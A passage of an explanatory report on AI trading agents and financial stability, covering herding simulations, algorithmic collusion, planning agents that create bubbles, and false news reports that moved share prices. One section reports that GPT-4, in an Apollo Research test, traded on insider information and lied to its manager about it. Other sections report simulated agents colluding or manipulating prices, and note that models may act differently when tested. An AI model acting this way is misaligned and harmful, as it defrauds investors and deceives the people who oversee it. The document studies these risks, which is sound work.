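Varying the risk rules gives clients different volatility targets and different thresholds for selling after a loss, so fewer agents sell on the same day. When agents' combined orders reach 20% of a day's normal volume, the trading limit caps them at 10%. The limit applied on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% with the other two safeguards in place.

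Whether varying the rules or slowing trading works better also depends on the risk rule. In a market where every agent had a volatility target, varying the rules cut tail losses by 65% and slower trading cut them by 19%. Where every agent sold after a large loss, slower trading cut tail losses by 34%, and varying the rules had no clear effect.

More providers made almost no difference because the market falls when risk checks trigger selling by everyone, and those checks work the same way whichever company supplies the AI model. A shared opinion crowds clients into the same shares but causes little selling of the market as a whole, because an agent that favours one share usually sells another to buy it. More personal advice raised the effective number to about six but slightly increased the tail loss.

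Kohli still recommends a variety of models to reduce crowding in individual shares, but the results only weakly support this. Having ten equal providers reduced this crowding by 1% to 5%, while more personal advice reduced it by 10% to 15%. Variety helped much more when false information reached only one provider's model.

The combined safeguards had no measurable cost to clients. In the main simulations, clients were better off by the equivalent of 0.36% a year, mostly because slower trading is cheaper. Under other assumptions, the estimates ranged from a loss of 1.03% to a gain of 2.73%. None of these was clearly different from zero, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a cost.

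### The assumptions behind the simulation

This is a single independent researcher's model, and its agents are formulas rather than language models. Kohli repeated the test of the combined safeguards under 14 alternative assumptions, and the reduction in tail losses stayed between 59% and 70%, but all the tests kept the same basic design.

The most important assumption is that many agents have automatic rules for selling in a crisis and estimate risk in the same way. Kohli took the rules from existing investment strategies, but no one knows how many real AI agents will use them. If few do, there will be much less selling for the safeguards to prevent.

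The result for providers holds only if agents' opinions are mostly about which shares to prefer. If one widely used model became pessimistic about shares in general, its clients' agents would sell shares across the market instead of swapping one for another, and the number of providers could then matter a great deal.

The direction of these results is more useful than the exact percentages. The simulations represent other investors only through the formula for price impact. In a real market, bargain hunters might buy what the agents sell and limit the fall, while traders who expected this selling might sell first and deepen it. When Kohli let price impact rise to as much as three times its normal level during stress, one of three simulated markets collapsed, although none did with the combined safeguards.

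### Do language models really trade alike?

Ross and colleagues gave seven actual language models 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between a share's price and its fair value, the price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Any sensible trader would buy an underpriced share, so agreement on that is weak evidence that the models share habits. The team therefore predicted each model's trades from its response to the price gap, and compared the models only on how their trades differed from those predictions.

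The leftover parts were more alike among more capable models. Averaging the trades of many models reduced the random variation in those parts to 0.010, about half the 0.021 of a single model, but could not reduce it further. Kohli's p of 0.48 comes from the ratio of these two numbers, so the two studies are not independent evidence that AI models hold similar views.

Whether two models came from the same company had no statistically significant effect. Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers would not address the main cause of similar behaviour, but the evidence for this is weak. Each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. The models came from only four companies, so few pairs share a company, and such a small comparison could easily miss a real effect. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers, which would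 make them look less alike even if their underlying tendencies were the same.

In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues found that similar behaviour was not harmful in itself. They tested one model at a time, putting copies of it into a simulated market for a single share, along with traders who bought and sold at random. The share's fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price stayed closer to fair value as language models replaced the random traders. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and fair value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

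The effect reversed when every agent received misleading commentary. Eight commentary items in each round said that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the average gap between price and fair value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral. However, the misleading items also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether they would follow bad instructions. Real traders would also see conflicting reports and might stop trusting a source that was repeatedly wrong.

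Kohli's simulation and the work of Ross and colleagues give different reasons to doubt that more model providers would prevent a crash. Ross and colleagues find that capable models from different companies already behave alike. In Kohli's simulation, similar opinions matter less than similar rules for selling. A market with only one stock cannot test Kohli's explanation, because agents have no other stock to switch to. A useful next experiment would give real language models many stocks to choose from and let them respond to falling prices.

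### Project Logos

Central banks are building something close to that experiment. In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, launched *Project Logos* with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project is a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. It will compare them, under controlled conditions, with managers that follow fixed rules. It will also examine how the models interpret information, divide up money and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

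The project has not published any findings yet, so it cannot confirm or contradict Kohli's results. The comparison with fixed rules should be especially useful, because Kohli assumed that agents would follow such rules. If language models override them in a crisis, by waiting for prices to recover or selling even sooner, Kohli's estimates could be too high or too low.

### The Bank of England's assessment

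The Bank of England treats herding by AI agents as a plausible future risk. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no current threat to the financial system from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The parliamentary committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this in April 2026 and described its plans to test for herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

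Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, explained its reasoning in a June speech, *Agents of change*. Breeden (2026) warned that agents might respond in similar ways to the same trigger and amplify price movements during a crisis. She also cited evidence from a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research. She cautioned that this could change quickly.

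The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* reached a similar conclusion. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee judged that agents still had limited use in the most important financial functions. The committee warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, even if each agent did what its owner wanted. It called for safeguards to develop as agents gain more authority.

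A survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October gives some idea of how much authority agents have. Of the financial firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of work, including tasks such as answering customers' emails that pose little danger to share prices, so they do not show how much trading is done by agents.

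The Bank's position is reasonable on this evidence. Neither simulation shows that agents are destabilising markets now, and Kohli acknowledges that such agents do not yet trade on a large scale. But the most effective safeguards in Kohli's model are design choices, which firms could make more easily before millions of clients have the same settings.

### Would a market-wide halt help?

Breeden suggested that markets might need an equivalent of circuit breakers or kill switches for AI. A kill switch immediately stops a program, a firm's orders or a class of agents. A pause in trading can give buyers time to arrive and people time to look for a fault. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash seems to have given buyers that time.

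The main objection to a halt is that it can bring selling forward. Investors who expect to be locked in may rush to sell as prices approach the threshold, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. The usual example is China in January 2016, when a new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on two days in the rule's first week. On the second day, it reached the 7% limit within minutes of reopening after the pause, and the regulator then suspended the rule.

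The US experience is more encouraging. The 7% breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, and the market did not reach the 13% level on any of them. A later review by the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed trading. The difference is likely partly because China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so investors had good reason to fear a second halt as soon as the first ended. But prices might have fallen on those days under any rule. Neither case involved AI agents on a large scale.

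Agents could respond to a halt in two ways. An agent that follows a volatility target, as in Kohli's simulation, does not look ahead to the threshold, so it would not sell early. Its estimate of volatility would still be high after the fifteen-minute halt, so it would send its remaining orders when trading resumed. A more capable agent that plans ahead might see the halt coming and sell first. If many agents did this, the magnet effect could be stronger and faster than it is among people.

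A market-wide halt would also come too late for most of the losses Kohli describes. The simulation includes the 7% breaker, but the tail loss was only 1.41% when agents managed 5% of the market. The breaker began to matter in a harsher version, where every agent had an automatic selling rule and price impact grew in direct proportion to orders. Even then, it took effect on only 0.32% of days. Kohli concludes that market-wide breakers remain necessary but "act late".

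A kill switch just for AI agents could act sooner, but exchanges would need to know which orders came from agents. Business Quarter reports that financial firms have yet to establish which system started a transaction and on whose authority. The switch could also remove buyers during a sell-off, because it would stop every agent, including those that were buying. When Ross and colleagues gave language models accurate information, the models bought underpriced shares and moved prices closer to fair value.

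A market-wide halt is therefore most useful when a fault is driving the selling and people can repair it during the pause. It helps less when the selling comes from risk rules that are working as designed, where varied settings and slower trading are better suited. Kohli's limit on agents' share of trading is a middle option because it slows the selling without closing the market. It might also have a magnet effect if agents learned about the 20% threshold and hurried to sell before reaching it. The simulation does not test this because Kohli's agents do not plan ahead.

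## Trading agents that collude or manipulate prices

Herding can hurt investors without benefiting anyone, but trading agents can also profit at other investors' expense. They can collude, which here means competing less hard than traders who each pursue their own immediate profit. They can also manipulate a price by pushing it away from fair value and profiting when it returns. People usually have to communicate to do either, which leaves evidence, but in simulations learning programs have done both without communicating.

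*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) provides the main evidence on collusion. Its simulated market has speculators, who get early information about what an asset is worth, and noise traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker and long-term investors trade with them. In a workshop discussion of the paper, Yang (2025) describes the set-up as a repeated version of Kyle's 1985 trading game, a standard model in which informed traders' orders move the price against them. Dou, Goldstein and Ji replaced the speculators with programs that learn by trial and error and are much simpler than language models.

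### Why trading less can earn more

Suppose two speculators learn that a share priced at $100 is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume they pay the final price for all their shares.

| Shares bought by each speculator | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 and 4,000 | $108.00 | $16,000 and $16,000 |
| 3,000 and 3,000 | $106.00 | $18,000 and $18,000 |
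| 4,500 and 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

The first row is the competitive result because neither speculator could earn more by changing only its own order. A cartel would choose the second row, but a cartel is hard to sustain because a speculator who expects its rival to buy 3,000 shares can earn an extra $2,250 by buying 4,500.

Dou and his co-authors compare the programs' profits with those under competition and under a perfect cartel. In this example, a profit of $17,000 each would be halfway between the two. The speculators' restraint hurts other investors, who get $106 instead of $108 when they sell to the speculators and can learn less from the price about what the share is worth. In the simulations, collusion also reduced liquidity.

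### How the programs learn

The programs use a method called Q-learning. Each keeps a table with an estimate of how much profit every possible action will bring in every market condition. After each round of trading, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

New estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit + d × best estimate for the next round)

Here *a* is the weight on the latest experience, and *d* sets how much future profit counts. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, less often over time. Its only objective is profit, and it cannot message its rivals.

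In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank conference, Goldstein (2026) explains that the programs colluded when there was little noise trading and, for quite different reasons, when there was a lot, but not in between.

### Punishment when there is little noise

With few noise traders, a program can tell from the price roughly what its rivals have done. In the example, a price of $107.50 instead of $106 would mean that somebody had bought too much. The programs learn that the others start trading aggressively when the price passes a threshold. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy.

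If the punishment is two rounds of full competition, the speculator that bought 4,500 shares gains $2,250 at first but then earns $16,000 instead of $18,000 in each of those rounds, losing $4,000 in total. Restraint is therefore more profitable, as long as the speculator gives enough weight to future rounds.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a research review, adds that collusion by punishment arises only if prices do not already reflect most of the available information and if the speculators' informational advantage is not too large.

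### Good strategies discarded when there is a lot of noise

When noise traders move the price a great deal, a program cannot tell whether a rival has bought too much. The programs still trade too cautiously, but in this case because they have learned incorrectly. Goldstein and his co-authors call this "artificial stupidity", and use "artificial intelligence" for the price trigger.

Suppose one program in the example always buys 3,000 shares. The other would earn $18,000 by buying 3,000 and $20,000 by buying 4,000, and it has estimated both correctly. It then buys 4,000 in a round when noise traders push the price up by another $10, and it loses $20,000. If it gives the latest result a weight of 10% and ignores future rounds, its new estimate for buying 4,000 is 0.9 × $20,000 − 0.1 × $20,000, or $16,000. That is lower than its $18,000 estimate for buying 3,000, so it stops placing the larger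 order.

Bad luck can have a more lasting effect than good luck. When good luck leads a program to overestimate a strategy, the program keeps using it, and ordinary results bring the estimate down. But it rarely retries a strategy it has underestimated, so that mistake can last. Larger orders are also more exposed to bad luck, because a $10 price movement changes the result by $40,000 for 4,000 shares but by only $30,000 for 3,000.

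The review notes that this kind of collusion persists even in efficient markets. However, it may be easier to fix than collusion enforced by punishment. If the program gave its latest experience a weight of 1%, the bad round would lower its estimate only to $19,600, and it would keep placing the larger order. A firm that noticed the error could earn more by correcting it, whereas a program that abandons a price-trigger arrangement is punished.

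### How quickly programs learn to collude

Economists first studied this problem in ordinary product markets, where learning programs set prices for competing firms. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two such firms with a more modern learning method. The programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, they learned punishments that made it unprofitable to undercut the other firm for one period.

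A program would need 137 years to complete 50,000 periods if it changed its price once a day, but only about 14 hours if it did so every second. Because trading programs act quickly, they are better suited than most to learning this way. But Frick's simulated customers responded to prices completely predictably, while real share prices are noisy, so learning could take much longer in a stock market.

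### Planning agents that create a bubble

The Q-learning programs above react to past results. In a second paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave simulated speculators some ability to anticipate how their trades would affect later prices. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presented the work to a wider audience in October. The market in this paper also includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means. With invented prices, the trade works like this:

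1. **Buying together.** Good news raises a share's value from $100 to $104. Two speculators hear it first and each buy 1,000 shares at an average of $103. Their orders push the price to $106, which is already too high.
2. **Selling to the followers.** Positive-feedback investors see the rise and buy, taking the price to $112. The speculators sell them all 2,000 shares at an average of $110.
3. **The reversal.** The speculators' selling turns the price around. The followers sell as it falls, and it returns to $104.

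Each speculator makes $7,000. The followers lose $12,000 between them, and the other $2,000 comes from people who sold before they heard the good news. The same trade can work in reverse, with speculators driving a price too low and buying back from people who sold in a panic.

Timing is difficult because each speculator has an incentive to sell just before the other. According to Goldstein, the programs sustain the arrangement with something like a price trigger, but more complex. The researchers' simpler Q-learning programs did not produce this pattern. Goldstein considers the pattern a greater concern for regulators than collusion because it makes prices more volatile and fragile.

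The trade also depends on the other investors. If few people chased rising prices, the speculators would have nobody to sell to at $110. If arbitrageurs had enough money, they could sell at $106 and stop the bubble from forming.

An agent might also use words to get other traders to follow its lead. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a simulated trader that controlled a language model posting on a social media feed. The trader learned to use the posts to influence another program that traded on public mood, and its own profit rose by about 50%.

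### An experiment with a "manipulator"

*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik et al., 2026) trained three kinds of trading agent on hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies (AAVE, ETC and SUI). At each step an agent could buy, sell or hold, with anywhere from none to all of its money invested. An "arbitrageur" earned rewards for risk-adjusted profit. A "manipulator" received a bonus for trading often, to roughly imitate traders who create a false impression of activity. A "herd-follower" received a bonus for following recent price trends.

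Aldridge and colleagues counted the hours in which each agent lost more than 2%. Herd-followers had the most of these episodes, though the episodes were short, while manipulators had the fewest and longest. Arbitrageurs' returns were the most volatile, but their risk-adjusted performance was the steadiest. They conclude that regulators should target particular kinds of behaviour instead of setting uniform limits on volatility or turnover.

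The experiment supports little of that conclusion. Each agent traded alone against recorded prices that its orders could not change, so the manipulator could not manipulate the market. The results cover about 1,750 hours, or 73 days, for each of three coins whose prices tend to move together. The team judged patterns by looking at charts, and the paper describes the results as averages of five training runs in one place and as single runs in another. With one of the two learning methods, the arbitrageur stopped investing in two of the coins. The experiment is at most a source of hypotheses about a market where the agents trade with one another.

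### Would this happen in a real market?

Goldstein argues that experiments on programs should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because a program cannot detect that it is in a laboratory. That is true of Q-learning, but the simulated market also has to be realistic. In a simulation, the same programs can trade with each other for a very large number of rounds under stable rules. In real markets, traders enter and leave, firms update their software, and conditions change before a program has finished learning. A new trader that bought 4,000 shares while the others held back would also take some of their profit. The argument applies less clearly to language models, because some can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

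The closest real-world evidence comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied the spread of pricing software among them. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only after both appeared to have adopted the software. This fits the simulations, although the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used it. For financial trading, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that records coordination between agents from different firms in a live market.

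The simulations therefore show that trading agents can collude without communicating, but not how common this is likely to be. Punishment strategies seem most plausible in markets where a few fast traders meet repeatedly. The bubble needs more favourable conditions, because the speculators must have both followers and weak opposition.

### A model that traded on inside information

The learning programs above have no concept of a rule they are breaking, but the language model in a 2023 experiment did. For *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used GPT-4 as a stock trader at a simulated firm. It received messages that the firm was doing badly and needed better results. A colleague then gave it a tip about an unannounced merger and mentioned that management disapproved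 of insider trading. The model could reason in a private text area, make trades and report to its manager.

GPT-4 traded on the tip about three quarters of the time. In roughly nine out of ten of those cases, it hid the real reason from its manager, for example by attributing the trade to market trends. It usually repeated the lie when the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger. It traded illegally less often when the researchers reduced the pressure or told it more firmly not to.

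These rates apply to GPT-4, an old model, in a scenario designed to tempt it. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B also concealed insider trading in a version of the scenario. Its detector, trained on the model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers across its tests while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024) found that models playing the head of a financial firm differed widely in how often they misused customers' money to pay the firm's debts. Neither study tested the models available in late 2026, so a firm would have to test the models it uses.

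### Agreement and intent in the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a central US competition law, prohibits a "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Courts have long held that firms do not break it merely by watching and responding to one another's prices. Goldstein notes that regulators have relied on evidence of communication or intent because they assumed people could hardly sustain collusion without them. Learning programs weaken that assumption, because two firms could each install one in good faith and still end up earning cartel profits.

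Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that this should not be called collusion, since the word means a secret agreement and Dou and his co-authors say there is none. Brown has a point about blame, especially where programs trade cautiously because of a learning error. But other investors would still trade at less accurate prices, whatever the behavior is called. The competitive benchmark already allows for normal caution, too. In the earlier example, competing speculators stop at 4,000 shares because their own orders raise the price, and collusion is the further reduction to 3,000.

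Manipulation laws raise a similar problem. The US Securities Exchange Act prohibits a series of trades that moves a share's price if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. The planning speculators do induce others to buy, but their developers may have told them only to maximise profit. The table of numbers inside a Q-learning program does not record a purpose. A language model might leave more evidence in its written reasoning, as GPT-4 did in the private text area. But GPT-4's report to the manager would have misled an investigator.

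The Market Abuse Regulation, which has separate EU and UK versions, covers trades that are likely to give misleading signals about a price. Regulators can impose civil penalties under it without proving that anyone meant to mislead, so it fits the artificial bubble better than the US rule does. It is much less useful against quiet collusion, where the speculators place genuine orders that are smaller than they would be under competition.

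### Proposed remedies

Goldstein suggests that regulators may need to stop relying on proof of communication or intent, but does not set out a replacement. Regulators could look at outcomes instead, but they do not know what a real share is worth, while researchers know the value of a simulated one. If the share in the example were worth $109, two honest competitors would buy 3,000 shares each and the price would reach $106, which is exactly what a cartel would do if the share were worth $112.

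Testing agents before firms use them avoids this problem, since the tester sets the true value. The test would have to include several agents at once, because collusion arises from their interaction. Testing a firm's agent only against copies of itself could miss how it interacts with a rival's agent. A supervisor could test different firms' agents together, but firms would have to hand over valuable code, and agents that continued to learn could change after passing.

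Records from live trading would help with that, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* argues that supervisors need records of coordination across firms. An artificial bubble should be easier to find in such records than restrained trading, because it leaves a rise and fall in the price. Aldridge and colleagues propose watching for unusually high turnover and charging higher fees to traders who cancel many orders. Those measures target traders who create false activity, so they might miss the planning speculators, who could buy once, sell once and cancel nothing. The order checks that Knight lacked would not help either.

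Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England said in a 2024 speech that AI trading agents might collude in ways that evade detection, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. He called for rigorous testing and warned that heads of trading would be held responsible if something went wrong. He returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a Bank of England speech, *Principals and Agents*. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports his warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

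According to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*, Hall has also argued that regulators need to successfully apply the existing rules for people to AI trading agents. One way to do this is to make a head of trading responsible. Nobody would then have to prove what an agent intended, and the firm would have a reason to find out how its agent behaves before other traders do.

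## False news reports that moved share prices

A false statement can move prices, just as a buy or sell order can, if enough traders believe it. False reports moved the whole US stock market in April 2013, May 2023 and April 2025. There is no evidence that an AI agent wrote any of them. Hackers sent the 2013 report, the 2023 report included an image that an unknown person probably made with an AI image generator, and the 2025 report distorted a television interview. They are useful precedents because an agent with a posting tool could publish the same words, and because both programs and people trade on headlines.

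### The hijacked Associated Press account, 2013

At 1:07:50 p.m. on 23 April 2013, a tweet from the account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, falsely reported that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported the Syrian government, had taken over the account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*, the group stole passwords through spear-phishing, which means tricking people into revealing them with tailored messages.

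Other users retweeted the message about 4,000 times, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). In *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, Baldauf and Mollner (2016) used exchange records to time the reaction and found that a Toronto-listed fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 0.95% in just over two minutes. At 1:10:02 an AP reporter tweeted that the agency had been hacked, and the price recovered about as quickly as it had fallen. The agency issued a formal statement at 1:12, according to the Associated Press (2013).

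Some of the sellers were probably programs that read the news, a practice Fortune (2013) called "high-frequency reading". These programs scan headlines and posts for words like "explosion", estimate whether the news is good or bad for prices, and send an order before a person could finish reading the sentence. People reacted too. A Chicago futures broker said customers phoned for confirmation after seeing the AP headline. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, an academic study of the episode, warns that it is hard to establish how much of the fall algorithms caused because firms keep them secret.

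Buyers also disappeared. Market makers offer to buy and sell throughout the day, and when bad news arrives, their offers to buy are suddenly too high. Baldauf and Mollner found that faster firms cancelled those offers in time and posted new ones at lower prices, while slower firms were left buying at the old price. Baldauf and Mollner valued these trades using prices at 1:10:00, when the tweet still appeared to be true, so a slow firm that kept its shares would have recovered the loss a few minutes later. One gold trader withdrew all his offers as soon as the price moved strangely, according to The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013). Many firms had done the same in the Flash Crash.

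### The Pentagon image, 2023

On 22 May 2023, an image of black smoke beside a large building spread online with the claim that it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. It first appeared on Facebook, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023), and nobody has established who made it. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, pointed to errors typical of AI-generated images, such as grass that faded into concrete (quoted in Marcelo, *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market*, 2023).

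The timing suggests that the fake image of a Pentagon explosion played a small part in the fall in share prices, although journalists widely described it as possibly the first AI-generated image to move the market. An account on Twitter (now X) had posted the image by about 8:42 a.m., according to ABC News' *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion*. Trading opened at 9:30, but prices did not begin to fall until 10:06, when Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous account with more than 650,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, posted the claim as a text headline with no picture.

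CNN's *‘Verified’ Twitter accounts share fake image of ‘explosion’ near Pentagon, causing confusion* (2023) reports that the S&P 500 went from a gain of 0.02% at 10:06 to a loss of 0.15% at 10:09, and was positive again by 10:11. Other reports put the fall at about 0.3%. Another account imitating Bloomberg posted the fake image at 10:11, after the index had recovered. The Russian state broadcaster RT and an Indian television channel also repeated the claim.

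Share prices recovered well before any official denial. The Day's *A tweet about a Pentagon explosion was fake. It still went viral* reports that Nate Hiner, a fire captain in Arlington, Virginia, took a call about the reported explosion at 10:10. He found no fire or medical calls near the Pentagon on the emergency system and realised within about five minutes that the report was false. Walter Bloomberg passed on a Pentagon denial at 10:24, and Hiner published his own at 10:27, after contacting the Defense Department and the Pentagon's police. Traders had evidently stopped believing the claim before either denial, perhaps because no other pictures or witnesses had appeared.

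### The tariff report, 2025

The third report was good news, and it moved prices far more. On 7 April 2025 share prices were falling because of new US tariffs. A Fox News interviewer asked the White House adviser Kevin Hassett about a 90-day tariff pause, and he replied only that the president would decide. Czopek's *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause* (2025) and CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) reconstruct what followed.

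| Time (a.m. unless stated) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:30 | Hassett gives the interview |
| 10:09 | Share prices begin to climb |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with roughly 1,000 followers, posts that Trump is considering a pause for every country except China |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, by now with about 850,000 followers, repeats it |
| 10:15 | Presenters on CNBC, a business news channel, read it on air |
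| 10:19 | Reuters publishes it, citing CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports a White House denial |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X calls it fake news |
| 12:28 p.m. | Reuters formally withdraws its alert |

The value of US shares swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025). The Associated Press reported that the S&P 500 went from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, and was roughly flat by midday. Not all of that rise came from the false post, because prices had already begun to recover from their lows.

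Nobody has identified who first wrote the headline. Hammer Capital said it was repeating what trading desks had been circulating since 10:09, which would explain why prices rose before its post. There is no sign that AI was involved.

The rise in prices that the rumour caused also helped it to spread, by making it seem true. The people behind Walter Bloomberg told the Wall Street Journal that they had judged the headline credible partly because the market was moving. CNBC's presenters were looking for an explanation of the rally when they found the same headline.

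Two days later Trump announced a 90-day delay to some tariffs for every country except China. Investors who bought on the false report may have profited if they still held their shares, but those who sold after the denial missed any gain from the announcement.

### Who loses when the price recovers

People who sell when a false report pushes an index down can lose money even if the index fully recovers. In 2013 the S&P 500 fell 14 points to 1,563.03 after a false tweet, according to Newsday (2013), so it started at about 1,577. Suppose three investors each had $100,000 when the tweet appeared. One did nothing. The other two had standing instructions to sell if the index fell below 1,565, and both sold at 1,564 and bought back at 1,577. One of these two held futures contracts worth ten times her money.

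| Investor | Position | Loss after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | $100,000 | $0 |
| Sold and bought back | $100,000 | About $825 |
| Sold and bought back with futures | $1,000,000 | About $8,250 |

The futures trader lost more than 8% of her money, even though the index returned to its earlier level. Whoever bought from her at 1,564 made the same amount. A false report of good news harms buyers instead. Someone who bought in April 2025 when the index was up 3.4%, and sold after that gain had disappeared, lost about 3.3%.

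These losses are real but much smaller than the headline figures. International Business Times reported that the 2013 fall took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500, but most shareholders did not trade. Between 1:09 and 1:12 p.m., traders exchanged about 620,000 of the most popular S&P 500 futures contracts, each worth $50 per index point. Even if every sale had been at the low, the sellers would have lost only about $430 million compared with the price before the tweet. Trades in shares, bonds and other contracts would add to that.

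### When one AI provider spreads the error

A public headline reaches everyone, but false information could also enter through a single company's AI model. Kohli tested both in the simulated market where agents manage clients' savings. For five days, some agents formed their views from false pessimistic information of the kind a poisoned news source might supply. The table shows how much further the market fell than in an identical simulation without the false information.

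| Models receiving the false information | Extra fall |
|---|---|
| Largest provider, serving 80% of agents | 1.05% |
| Largest provider, serving 40% of agents | 0.67% |
| One of ten equal providers | 0.19% |
| Every provider, with one serving 80% of agents | 1.22% |
| Every provider, with ten of equal size | 1.28% |

Kohli puts the effect of compromising the dominant provider at about 5.7 times that of compromising one of ten equal providers (5.5 times using the rounded figures). Having more providers did not reduce the falls caused by automatic selling rules, but here it limits how many agents one error can reach, which protects against a single very large fall. It also gives an attacker more targets. If every provider were equally likely to be compromised, smaller falls would happen more often, and ten falls of 0.19% add up to more than one of 1.05%.

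The 2013, 2023 and 2025 reports were public, so they resemble the test in which every provider received the error. In that test, having ten equal providers did not help, but varied risk rules, slower trading and a cap on agents' share of trading reduced the extra fall from 1.22% to 0.64%. Kohli chose the size and length of the error, and each result is an average of only four simulations.

### Cases from 2026

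No well-documented case from 2026 shows an AI agent writing a false market report or trading on one. The closest case involves a person using a chatbot. Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) reported in November that Christopher Woolcott had admitted forging documents and identities, with guidance from ChatGPT, to promote a fake £154 million takeover of the oil company Touchstone Exploration. He hoped to double the value of shares worth nearly £70,000. This was misuse by the operator, who chose the target and the plan himself.

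In June, a web hoax contaminated the search results of DuckDuckGo's AI search tool, which then stated that Trump had died, according to International Business Times UK's *DuckDuckGo AI Falsely Claimed Trump Died After Internet Hoax* (2026). There is no sign that this moved share prices. But the error is closer to what could go wrong with a trading agent, because an agent that used such a tool for research could sell on the false answer even if no attacker had targeted it. The language models that Ross and colleagues tested also followed misleading commentary when they were given nothing else.

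### Confirmation from a second source

Checking a second source would have worked well in 2013. The false tweet never appeared on AP's own news wire, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* pointed out, so a program that compared the two would have found a mismatch. The same check could have failed in 2025. By 10:19 a program could have found the tariff headline on two X accounts and in reports from CNBC and Reuters, but Reuters was citing CNBC, which had no confirmation of its own. The sources have to be independent, and the best check in this case was the original interview.

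Confirming a report takes time, and a firm that waits will lose money to faster rivals whenever the news is true. One compromise is to let a trading agent cancel its offers immediately but require it to find the original source before it buys or sells on a report. This protects the firm, although the market would lose liquidity if every agent cancelled at once. The agent also should not treat a price movement as confirmation.

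### Account security

Better account security could have prevented the 2013 hoax. AP's reporters had received repeated phishing messages before the attack, according to ASIS International's *Hack of AP Twitter Account* (2013). If logging in had also required a code from a phone, a stolen password would have been much less useful. News outlets should apply the same protection to any AI agent that can post for them, since its credentials are as useful to an attacker as a reporter's.

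Nobody needed to break into a news outlet's account to spread the false reports of 2023 and 2025, so better security at the outlets would not have stopped them. Twitter had begun selling the blue check marks that once showed it had verified an account's owner, so an imitator could buy one to look authoritative. Labels on AI-generated images would not have stopped the false headlines that were text.

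### Delays

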